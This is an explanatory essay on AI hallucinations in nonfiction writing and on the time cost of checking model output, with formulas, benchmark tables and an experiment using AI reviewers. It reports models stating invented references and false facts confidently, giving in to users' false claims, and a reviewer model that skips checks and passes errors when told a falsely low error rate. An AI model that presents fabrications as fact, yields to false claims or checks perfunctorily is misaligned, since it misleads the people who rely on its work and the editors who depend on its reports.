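# Where generative AI helps and where it does not: the cost of checking, and errors of fact in nonfiction writing

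## What hallucinations are and why output has to be checked

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Programs that produce text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical models that developers train on enormous collections of writing. Such a model can produce a page of orderly, fluent nonfiction in seconds. Some statements on the page may be false but read as smoothly as the true ones, so someone has to find them before the page goes to an editor, a client or a court.

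In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of the $440,000 price of a report. Deloitte had used generative AI to prepare it, and the report contained faulty citations and a faulty summary of a court case, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on a weblog. An escaped error is one that is still in the work when the writer hands it over or publishes it. Preventing escaped errors takes time, which reduces the time saved by drafting quickly with AI. Anyone choosing which work to give to a model therefore has to ask whether it still saves time once its output is as reliable as the work requires.

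### How a model writes

A language model writes one token, a word or a fragment of one, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model on huge amounts of text until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labeled true or false. In the second stage, post-training, developers use human ratings and graded tests to make the answers more useful and more accurate.

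A model working without search generates the author, title and year of a reference the same way it generates the rest of the sentence. It has no collection of sources to look them up in.

With web search, the software around the model fetches pages and adds their text to the input, so the next-word probabilities depend on those pages as well as on training. Drafting from supplied sources works the same way, except that the user provides the documents or notes and tells the model to write only from them. Both methods supply facts that the training text may have lacked, and both give the person checking something to compare the output with. But the model still composes the sentences, and it can add a detail that none of the sources contains. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of the time on 950 deliberately hard questions about law, research, medicine and coding.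 Web search roughly halved the best model's rate of hallucinated claims, to about 30%.

The page a model fetches may also be wrong. In December 2024, Google's AI summary included a plot and release date for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*. Willison traced both to a wiki where fans post films they have imagined. More generally, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains that a model that can search doesn't have to store every fact, but the system must still determine when to search and which source to trust.

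### Five kinds of factual error

People disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online information, complained in 2025 that the word once meant material made up out of nothing and now covers any mistake. In the strict sense, the *Encanto* summary was not a hallucination, because the model repeated what a real page contained. In the broader sense, a hallucination is content that a model presents as fact and that is false or has no basis in any source. This distinction is less useful to a writer who must answer for the text. The form of the error matters more in practice, because it determines what will expose the error.

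A fabricated source is a cited book, paper, court case or web page that does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, completed in 2001. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Anyone can catch such a fabrication by searching a library catalogue or a court database. Web addresses need checking too, even when the tool has searched the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of them are fabricated. The check should cover the title and authors as well as any identifying code. Rao and Callison-Burch, whose work is summarised in *MuninAI* (2026), compared the parts of reference entries across 931 papers and found that the DOI, the code that identifies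 a publication, was the least accurate part.

Checking that a source exists does not catch an unsupported citation, in which the source is real but does not contain the claim. Wikipedia editors say that such a claim "fails verification". Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote that SimpleQA, a well-known set of test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The reference was correct in every detail, but according to the paper, every question had to have an answer that does not change over time. To catch this kind of error, the checker has to open the source and read it, sometimes well beyond the abstract.

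AI tools can get a quotation wrong by changing a word or inventing the whole remark. In May 2026 the *New York Times* corrected an article that had attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. The only reliable way to check a quotation is to compare its wording with the original speech, recording or page. Failing to find a quotation online is only weak evidence that it was invented, because many genuine remarks have no online transcript.

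Some hallucinations are false statements that cite no source. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. A checker can look up a date if a reliable record exists. The faulty case summary in the Deloitte report is harder to check, because the checker would have to read the judgment and know enough law to see what the summary got wrong.

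Omission is the hardest error to catch. In February 2025, Willison wrote about OpenAI's deep research tool, which searches many pages and writes a long report with references. He observed that following the references exposes most hallucinations but not "misinformation by omission". Suppose a summary of a drug's effects accurately describes two favourable trials but leaves out a larger one that found no benefit. Every statement that can be compared with a source is correct, but the summary is still misleading, and only someone who knows the field or repeats the search will notice the gap.

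### Why models guess

When a model lacks a fact, it usually outputs a specific answer rather than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues trace this to both stages of training.

Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing: sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take a collection that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model as the sorter by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of error when it writes is at least

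2 × (its rate of error when sorting) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the actual frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday the middle term is small too, since 364 of the possible dates are wrong. So wherever sorting is hard, false output follows, even if the training text contained no errors.

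Sorting correct statements from incorrect ones is easy where the text has a pattern, as spelling does, but close to impossible for an arbitrary fact that appears once or never. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the proof implies that the pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors about capital cities, which appear in the text very often.

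This account doesn't easily explain invented references, which matter to nonfiction writers. Authors, journals and libraries mention most published works many times, so models ought to cite them accurately, but they often invent references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database.

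Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that declines has no chance. Of ten widely used tests that they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. In a comparison OpenAI published, its older o4-mini model answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. A ranking by accuracy still puts the older model first. Human ratings also discourage models from expressing uncertainty, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because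 raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. In their 2026 paper, they tested this on four leading models, which declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by declining every question. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that much smaller open models responded even less to the stated threshold. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share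 by less than one percentage point.

The main objection to the incentive account is that a model may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, however its developers grade it. Yona and colleagues distinguish calibration from the ability to tell correct answers from errors. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. In a simulation with a realistic level of the second ability, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. If Yona and colleagues are right, developers who want a useful product will keep accepting some errors, and better scoring will change the balance between errors and lost correct answers without removing the trade-off.

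Both accounts can hold, and the OpenAI comparison suggests where each applies. The newer model's error rate was 49 percentage points lower and its accuracy only two points lower, which looks like a good trade, though the two models differ in other ways too. Declining to answer sacrifices few correct answers when most of the guesses would be wrong. It sacrifices many more when a model is usually right and its remaining errors look just like its correct answers, as they do for a writer with a good model and a mostly accurate draft.

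Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system would never hallucinate if it relied on a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". They are right, but few people would want to write with such a system. Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer and flag their doubts sentence by sentence, which would at least show a checker where to start. They report that current models do this badly and sound confident when they should not.

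### What a check costs

Checking cost is the time or money spent finding out whether output is correct, not counting repairs. Checking can take far less time or money than producing the output. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which is practically impossible, although confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. He concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable where checking is far easier than producing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, notes that sudoku and crosswords are also much easier to check than to solve. Factual prose often takes longer to check than to produce, because a model can write in seconds a page that takes an afternoon to verify.

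A single checking estimate for a whole task is not enough, because one page can mix claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) treats the difficulty of checking as a property of the claim and shows why with logic puzzles. In the same puzzle, one clue may be enough to refute one wrong answer, while refuting another requires combining sixteen. The paper is about how models check what users tell them. Models gave in to a user's false claim 1.3% of the time when it concerned a well-established fact and 29.7% of the time when refuting it took many clues. The same distinction applies when people check what models write.

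The claims in one paragraph of a biography can take different amounts of work to check. The subject's year of birth needs one lookup. Checking that she quarrelled with her publisher over money may take an evening with the letters. It is harder to check that no earlier biographer noticed the quarrel, because a search for something that may not exist has no natural end. Cook makes the same point about proving that a problem has no solution. The claim that she was lonely that winter cannot be checked if she left no diary and nobody wrote about it.

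Most of the time spent checking AI output goes to reading the sources. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates extract and check a little over 120 claims from ten AI answers to research questions. This took around ten hours because the two had to understand the cited papers before they could judge whether the papers supported the claims. Even then, they disagreed about support for 7.5% of the claims. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research tools should link each key claim to the specific evidence for it, because mismatched or invented citations make verification slow or infeasible.

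The checker cannot limit this effort to the errors, because nothing marks them out beforehand. If 95 of 100 claims are right, finding the other five can still mean checking all hundred. The true claims may take longer to check than the false ones, since a single contrary record can disprove a false date, while confirming a true but obscure one may require several sources. This makes it tempting to over-trust the model, that is, to believe it errs less often than it does and so check too little. If nobody can check a claim, there is no checking work to do, but the writer has to cut the claim or present it openly as conjecture.

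## Deciding whether a task is worth giving to a model

Many decisions about using a model need no arithmetic. Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, suggests asking how much harm an error would do and how much work it would take to check the output, and he draws a chart with one on each axis. Image generation goes in the corner where both are low, because a bad picture rarely does much harm and a glance is enough to judge it. Code can go almost anywhere on the chart. Experienced programmers can fairly easily check code they could have written themselves, but someone who can't program shouldn't generate code for a safety-critical system.

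Nonfiction tasks fall in different parts of the same chart. A list of possible chapter titles takes no checking, and a bad title on the list does no harm. Misquoting an interview can do great harm, but checking the quotation takes a minute if the writer has the recording. Deloitte's report for the Australian government was in the worst corner because the errors were expensive and finding them meant reading case law. For such tasks, Cook advises making errors less harmful or checking faster. A writer could do the first by using the output only as private notes, or the second by having the model work from a few documents the writer already knows.

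For tasks in the middle of the chart, the writer also needs to know how long the work takes without a model and how often the model's output is usable.

### Estimating the time, retries included

The programmer Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, puts these quantities into one formula:

FF = (W + I + C + E) ÷ (P × H)

- H is the average time a person needs for the task without the model.
- W is the time it takes to write one prompt.
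- I is the time the model takes to answer, while the person waits.
- C is the time the person spends checking each answer.
- E is the price of one answer, converted into the working time that the same money would buy.
- P is the probability that an answer is good enough to finish the task, so that nobody has to prompt again.

The sum W + I + C + E is the time or money that one attempt takes. If one attempt in three succeeds, the user needs three attempts on average, which is why Glyph divides by P. Dividing by H compares the total with the time the task takes without the model. Using the model saves time or money if the result is below 1 and wastes it if the result is above 1.

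Glyph applies the formula to a case chosen to favor the model. The task takes a person 45 minutes. Writing the prompt takes five minutes, generating the answer takes one, and checking it takes five. The price is negligible. If one answer in two is usable, the fraction is 0.49, so the task takes about half as long with the model. The fraction rises to 0.73 if one answer in three is usable and to 0.98 if one in four is. At one in five it is 1.22, and the user would have finished sooner alone.

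People who estimate these numbers from memory tend to underestimate C and overestimate P. Glyph compares prompting with playing a slot machine, because a prompt that saves four hours is memorable, while losing ten minutes to a useless answer feels like an ordinary nuisance, even the twentieth time it happens. The remedy is to set a time limit before starting and record the minutes spent. Checking also takes longer than people expect from experience with colleagues. Misused technical terms reveal a person's lack of expertise, but a model uses the right terms even when its answer is wrong. When a beginner builds on a wrong answer, a senior colleague has to help fix the work, so C should include both people's time.

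Glyph's five-minute check is far too short for most researched prose. The two postgraduates who checked AI answers for Fan and colleagues needed about an hour per answer. If the checking time C is 60 minutes and half the answers are usable, the model saves time only on tasks that would take the writer more than 132 minutes unaided.

The formula also has two gaps that matter for writing. It counts a complete new attempt for every failure, although a writer who finds one wrong date on a good page will just correct the date. And it leaves out errors that the check misses. Careless checking lowers C and appears to raise P, so a careless checker gets a better score than a careful one.

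### How review time limits the gain

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI did a similar calculation with measured data in *GDPval* (2025). They collected 1,320 tasks based on real work in 44 occupations, including editing, journalism and law. For 220 of the tasks, professionals compared a model's output with an expert's without knowing which was which.

By the experts' own estimates, which other professionals reviewed, an average task took 404 minutes. Reviewing an output took 109 minutes. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced its output in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's 39% of the time. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task in the other 61% of cases. The average time is then

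4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which makes the expert 1.12 times faster than working alone. If the expert keeps asking until the model succeeds, the average is (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes, and the work goes 1.39 times faster. This second calculation is Glyph's fraction turned upside down, without the time for writing prompts or the price. Counting only the model's own time, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert.

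Whichever way the expert works, the model has to succeed in more than 28% of cases (113.5 ÷ 404) to save any time. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded in 12.5%, so it would have slowed the expert down. Even a model that always succeeded would leave 113.5 minutes of waiting and review, so the work could go at most 3.56 times faster.

The 1.12 figure depends heavily on the assumption that experts discard the model's version whenever they prefer their own. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost the comparison. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore replaces the single figure with a range. GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 times faster if every rejected draft must be fully redone, and 3.56 times faster if rejected drafts need no further work.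 Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time someone would spend reviewing the expert's unaided work, which also understates the model's benefit. However, they assumed that review catches every flaw, which favors the model, and they acknowledge that their figures don't include the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

For a nonfiction writer, the 2025 result was probably worse than the average suggests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (2025) gives GPT-5's success rate on plain-text tasks as 22%. With the average times above, a single try would have taken about 6% longer than working alone. Graders also did not mainly look for errors of fact. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons and found complaints about factual errors for 2.2% of GPT-5's outputs, fewer than for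 missing content or broken formatting. A grader can judge whether a report is complete and well organised without opening the works it cites, so 109 minutes may be too little to check a text with many references.

Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) gives a success rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The last row of the table uses the GPT-5.5 rate in the same formulas, with the times measured for GPT-5.

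| Model | Output as good as or better than the expert's | Speed with one try, then redo | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | about 2.3× | about 3.0× |

The rows may not be strictly comparable, because GPT-5.5's figure includes ties, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues define theirs as outright wins. But their 39% probably includes ties too, since the news site CoinGeek reported at the launch of GDPval that GPT-5 had won or drawn 38.8% of comparisons. OpenAI has switched to a different measure for models newer than GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that ranks models against one another, as in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 points, a clear improvement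 on GPT-5.5's 1,494, but these scores can't go into the formula because they don't show how often an expert would accept the output.

As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the total time. It took 109 of 360 minutes (30%) with GPT-5 and takes 109 of about 174 (more than 60%) with GPT-5.5. A perfect model would reduce the total only to 113.5 minutes, while halving the review time with GPT-5.5 would reduce it to about 120. Someone who already uses a strong model can therefore gain nearly as much from faster checking as from a model that never fails.

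### Putting a price on the errors that get through

Skipping review saves time at first but can leave errors to deal with later. Lijo illustrates this with two imagined analysts who must each write a one-page brief using figures from three companies' filings, a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. The careful analyst checks the model's draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, saving 62% of the time. The careless analyst reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six minutes, saving 93%, but hands over both wrong figures. The careful analyst's extra 28 minutes were the better use of time unless dealing with both errors later would take less than that in total.

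Lijo therefore argues for reporting two numbers together. Time saved is

1 − (average time with the tool ÷ average time without it),

where both times run from receiving the task to handing over the finished work. Excess escaped errors are the share of finished pieces that contain an error with the tool minus the share that do without it. An independent auditor has to count the errors in both sets without knowing which is which. The second number can be negative, since a tool may catch mistakes that the writer would have made alone.

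If the tool saves time and lets through no extra errors, the writer should use it. If it saves no time and removes no errors, the writer should not. When it saves time but lets more errors through, the decision depends on the break-even error cost:

minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task.

In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. The break-even time for fixing an error is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to fix. A tool that makes the work slower but more accurate is worth using only if an error takes longer to fix than the break-even time. Lijo also applied the formula to a trial in which consultants with GPT-4 were faster but wrong more often, and got a break-even time of about 48 minutes.

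Lijo leaves it to the user to estimate the harm an escaped error does, because it varies so much. Correcting a date on one's own website may take five minutes. The same wrong date in a printed book may do no harm if nobody cares about it, or a great deal if a chapter's argument depends on it. Some harm, such as losing a client, is hard to express in minutes. The person who saves the time may also not be the one who deals with the error. A freelancer who saves 18 minutes on an article has little reason to count the ten hours that an editor and a lawyer later spend on a complaint, but a publisher choosing rules for its writers should count both.

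### How long to go on checking

A writer can also ask how much checking is worthwhile. Lijo answers with mathematics that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946 to describe the search for a target. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ at five minutes, a checker finds the error 63% of the time within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. Each additional minute is worth less than the one before.

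Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error found in time, and c the minutes an escaped error costs later. Finding an error saves c − R minutes. In the next minute of checking, the checker will find an error with a probability of roughly the chance that one is still there and unfound, divided by κ. That minute is worth spending as long as the remaining chance is above

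q† = κ ÷ (c − R).

Checking down to that level takes κ × ln(q ÷ q†) minutes. If q is already below q†, checking isn't worth starting.

In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and an escaped error counts as a loss of 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. If a model gets one draft in ten wrong, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes, and 0.85% of finished pieces still contain an error. With a better model that gets one draft in a hundred wrong, the best checking time falls to 0.8 minutes but the share of finished pieces with an error stays the same, so the improvement only saves the user time. Readers see fewer errors only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. At that point the user stops checking, and any further improvement in the model reduces the errors in finished pieces.

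Making drafts easier to check saves time and lets fewer errors through. Suppose the writer cuts κ from 5 to 2.5 minutes, perhaps by having the model quote the passage that supports each claim. With one draft in ten wrong, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and the share of finished pieces with an error halves to 0.42%. If κ stays at 5 minutes but an escaped error wastes only 30 minutes, as it might in notes for a colleague, then q†, the share of drafts with an error above which checking makes sense, rises to 25%.

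All this requires the writer to know q. Someone who over-trusts the model will check too little and appear to be saving time. When the model gets one draft in ten wrong but the user believes it gets one in a hundred wrong, the user checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and errors survive in 8.5% of finished pieces instead of 0.85%. After counting the later consequences of those errors, Lijo finds that the user loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would waste only about seven minutes, so a writer who isn't sure how reliable a model is should err on the side of checking. Deciding to check less takes evidence, and "Checking an AI-assisted text before publication" discusses how many clean drafts are enough.

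### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of this model by having AI both draft and check the brief from the example, which gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from financial reports filed from July 2026 on, after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer could not already know them. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts, for instance by swapping digits or using another company's number. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's report at a time. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

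When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up none in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up all nine figures in just over half of reviews, and at 10% and above it did so in every review. The formula instead predicts a steady increase.

Lijo then planted errors in 30% of drafts and told the reviewer in one set of reviews that the rate was 3%. The reviewer checked about seven fewer of the nine figures than when it was given the true rate for the same drafts. It passed a wrong figure in 9 of 40 briefs (22.5%), compared with none when it was given the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, the reviewer given the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

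The false rate did not make the reviewer worse at judging what it saw. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors escaped only in reviews where it had not looked at such a line. Warning the reviewer did little good. In another set of 40 reviews, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of them it described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

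An editor who tells a checker, human or machine, that a text is probably fine may therefore weaken the check. The experiment gives some reason to leave such reassurance out of a reviewing model's instructions rather than add a warning to distrust it. Lijo did not test people, so the experiment is not direct evidence about them. A model that is told how serious each kind of error is, and follows that guidance, may also behave differently from a tired editor who has to guess.

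### Where the checking model may fail

Some of the formula's simplifications don't suit nonfiction. Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that the checker decides in advance how long to spend. But a long article may contain several errors, and finding one is usually a reason to look harder for others. Lijo also tried a variant in which the checker stops at the first error. The share of finished pieces with an error then fell slightly as the model's error rate rose, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts were wrong to 0.60% when 30% were. These results are close to the constant 0.85%, but the variant still allows only one error per draft.

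The exponential curve is a further assumption. It fits a checker who looks steadily through a text with no idea where the error is. A practised editor starts with names, dates and quotations, and may find most errors early and the rest very slowly. When Lijo used other curves, the exact formula for checking time failed, and the share of errors that escaped was no longer constant. But Lijo proves that the result about over-trust holds for any detection curve. A user who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer, or lets fewer errors through, than one who knows the true rate.

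In the experiment, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These results fit diminishing returns, and an exponential curve matched them slightly better than a straight line. But nine lookups covered the whole brief, so no errors escaped when the reviewer made all nine. The experiment therefore could not test the claim that a better model does not change how many errors escape.

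That claim is also doubtful for errors that the checker would never find. A summary that leaves out an important trial contains nothing for the checker to look up. Suppose a fifth of all errors are of this kind and the other numbers stay as in Lijo's example. When one draft in ten is wrong, 2% of finished pieces contain an error the checker couldn't have found, and another 0.85% contain one the checker could have found but didn't, for a total of about 2.85%. If the better model reduces both kinds of error equally, so that only 1% of its drafts are wrong, the total falls to 1% even without checking. So a better model can make careful work more accurate as well as faster, mainly where the checker lacks the knowledge or sources to catch the model's errors.

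### When checkers are in short supply

Economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about whole companies and economies in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automation, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because people's time is limited and they need experience to judge the work. As the gap widens, AI can do more work that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues conclude that people's capacity to verify output, rather than intelligence, will limit economic growth.

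Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by the cost of automating them and the cost of verifying the results, much as Cook sorts them by the costs of errors and of checking. Where both automation and verification are cheap, AI can safely take over. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because a firm can profit from skipping the check while its customers or the public bear the risk. The freelancer's 18 minutes is a smaller example of the same problem. Catalini and colleagues also use these two costs to explain why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds.

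The number of people who can check a model's work may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, and companies are giving those parts to AI. "The ladder is breaking," Catalini told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. In publishing, an assistant who never has to trace quotations to their sources may later, as an editor, fail to notice when one sounds wrong.

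The argument depends on verification remaining slow human work, and in some fields software already does it. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be to guarantee some order. The program Lean then verified the proof. Software can check a formal proof of any length step by step, but it can't check a biography that way. Catalini and colleagues don't regard the shortage as inevitable, and they recommend that companies and governments invest in verification.

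Another option is to have AI check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn against it because two models may share the same blind spots, so that the checker approves what the drafter got wrong. Lijo's reviewer and drafters were all Claude models, and the reviewer still corrected every wrong figure whose line it looked up, because the lookup gave it the company's own number and it didn't have to rely on its training. Comparing a claim with an outside source is a stronger check than asking a second model for its opinion. But Lijo had planted those errors, and the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none of its own in 140 briefs, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewer would miss mistakes that both models tend to make.

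Those 140 clean briefs also bear on how scarce checkers will be. On this simple task, having Claude Haiku 5.5 draft and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and the result was no more accurate. The drafting model was so reliable that the reviewer found nothing to correct after checking every line of 20 drafts. If models reach that level on more kinds of work, people can stop checking that work and spend their time checking the rest. Catalini and colleagues expect only limited relief, because companies will give AI longer and riskier tasks, which are harder to verify. Their model doesn't show which effect will be larger.

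An organisation whose few fact-checkers are already busy should compare tasks by how much writing time a model saves for each minute of fact-checking. Suppose using a model for one article saves the writer 60 minutes and takes 20 minutes of a fact-checker's time, while using it for another saves 90 minutes and takes 60. In an hour, a fact-checker could check three articles like the first, saving the writers three hours in total, or one like the second, saving an hour and a half.

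## How many errors to expect in a text

To use Lijo's formula for checking time, a writer has to estimate q, the share of drafts that contain an error. Published tests rarely report q for the kind of text the writer is checking. Most report how often a model gets a single question wrong, or how many whole answers contain an error. The writer has to convert that figure to q, and a careless conversion can be wrong by a factor of ten.

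### A chapter with 150 claims

A checkable claim is a statement that someone can compare with a source and find right or wrong. Suppose a 3,000-word chapter contains 150 of them, one for every 20 words, and each has the same probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 150 × p. If an error in one claim makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely, the chance that the chapter contains at least one is

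1 − (1 − p)^150.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 2% | 3 | 95% |
| 10% | 15 | nearly 100% |

These rates are only illustrations. But even at 0.5%, or one wrong claim in 200, the chapter is slightly more likely than not to contain an error. For a 95% chance of an error-free chapter, the model could get at most about one claim in 2,900 wrong.

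The length of a text matters as much as the error rate. If 2% of claims are wrong, a 300-word news item with 15 claims has a 26% chance of containing an error, and a book of twenty chapters with 150 claims each would contain about 60 errors.

The expected number is an average over many chapters. At a 2% error rate, about 5% of chapters would have no errors, 92% would have between one and six, and 3% would have seven or more. A checker who has found three errors therefore can't assume that the rest of the chapter has none.

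The last column of the table is q for this chapter. Lijo used a q of 10% for a one-page brief with nine figures. The chapter would have the same q only if the model got about one claim in 1,400 wrong.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Some of the most prominent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health, business and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and each has one short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The model has to answer without search or other tools, and is told to answer only if it is confident.

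A second model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. An admission that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues compute two percentages from these groups:

- Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
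- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. It means that on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. To find the share of all questions that it got wrong, multiply the hallucination rate by the share that it did not answer correctly:

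wrong answers ÷ all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting ambiguous ones. The new version has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The hallucination rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last two columns follow from the formula.

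| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 68% or more | 59% | 19% or less | 22% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |

Two of the accuracy figures are inferred. The figure for Opus 5.5 is based on its net score of 48, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on its rank. It is second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and therefore ahead of the older Claude Fable 5.1, which has a score of 68% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

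The last column, which leaves out partially correct answers, matters most to a writer because a text contains only the statements the model makes. On expert-level details recalled from memory, Opus 5.5 got about one answer in five wrong, compared with about one in 25 for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon achieved its lower error rate by leaving about half the questions without a full answer.

Whether to use a model that answers more questions depends on how much the writer plans to check. Out of 1,000 questions, Opus 5.5 would get about 73 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 127 more wrong. A writer who looks up every answer anyway may accept the extra wrong answers, because each wastes only one lookup, but one who will check only a sample would do better with Carbon.

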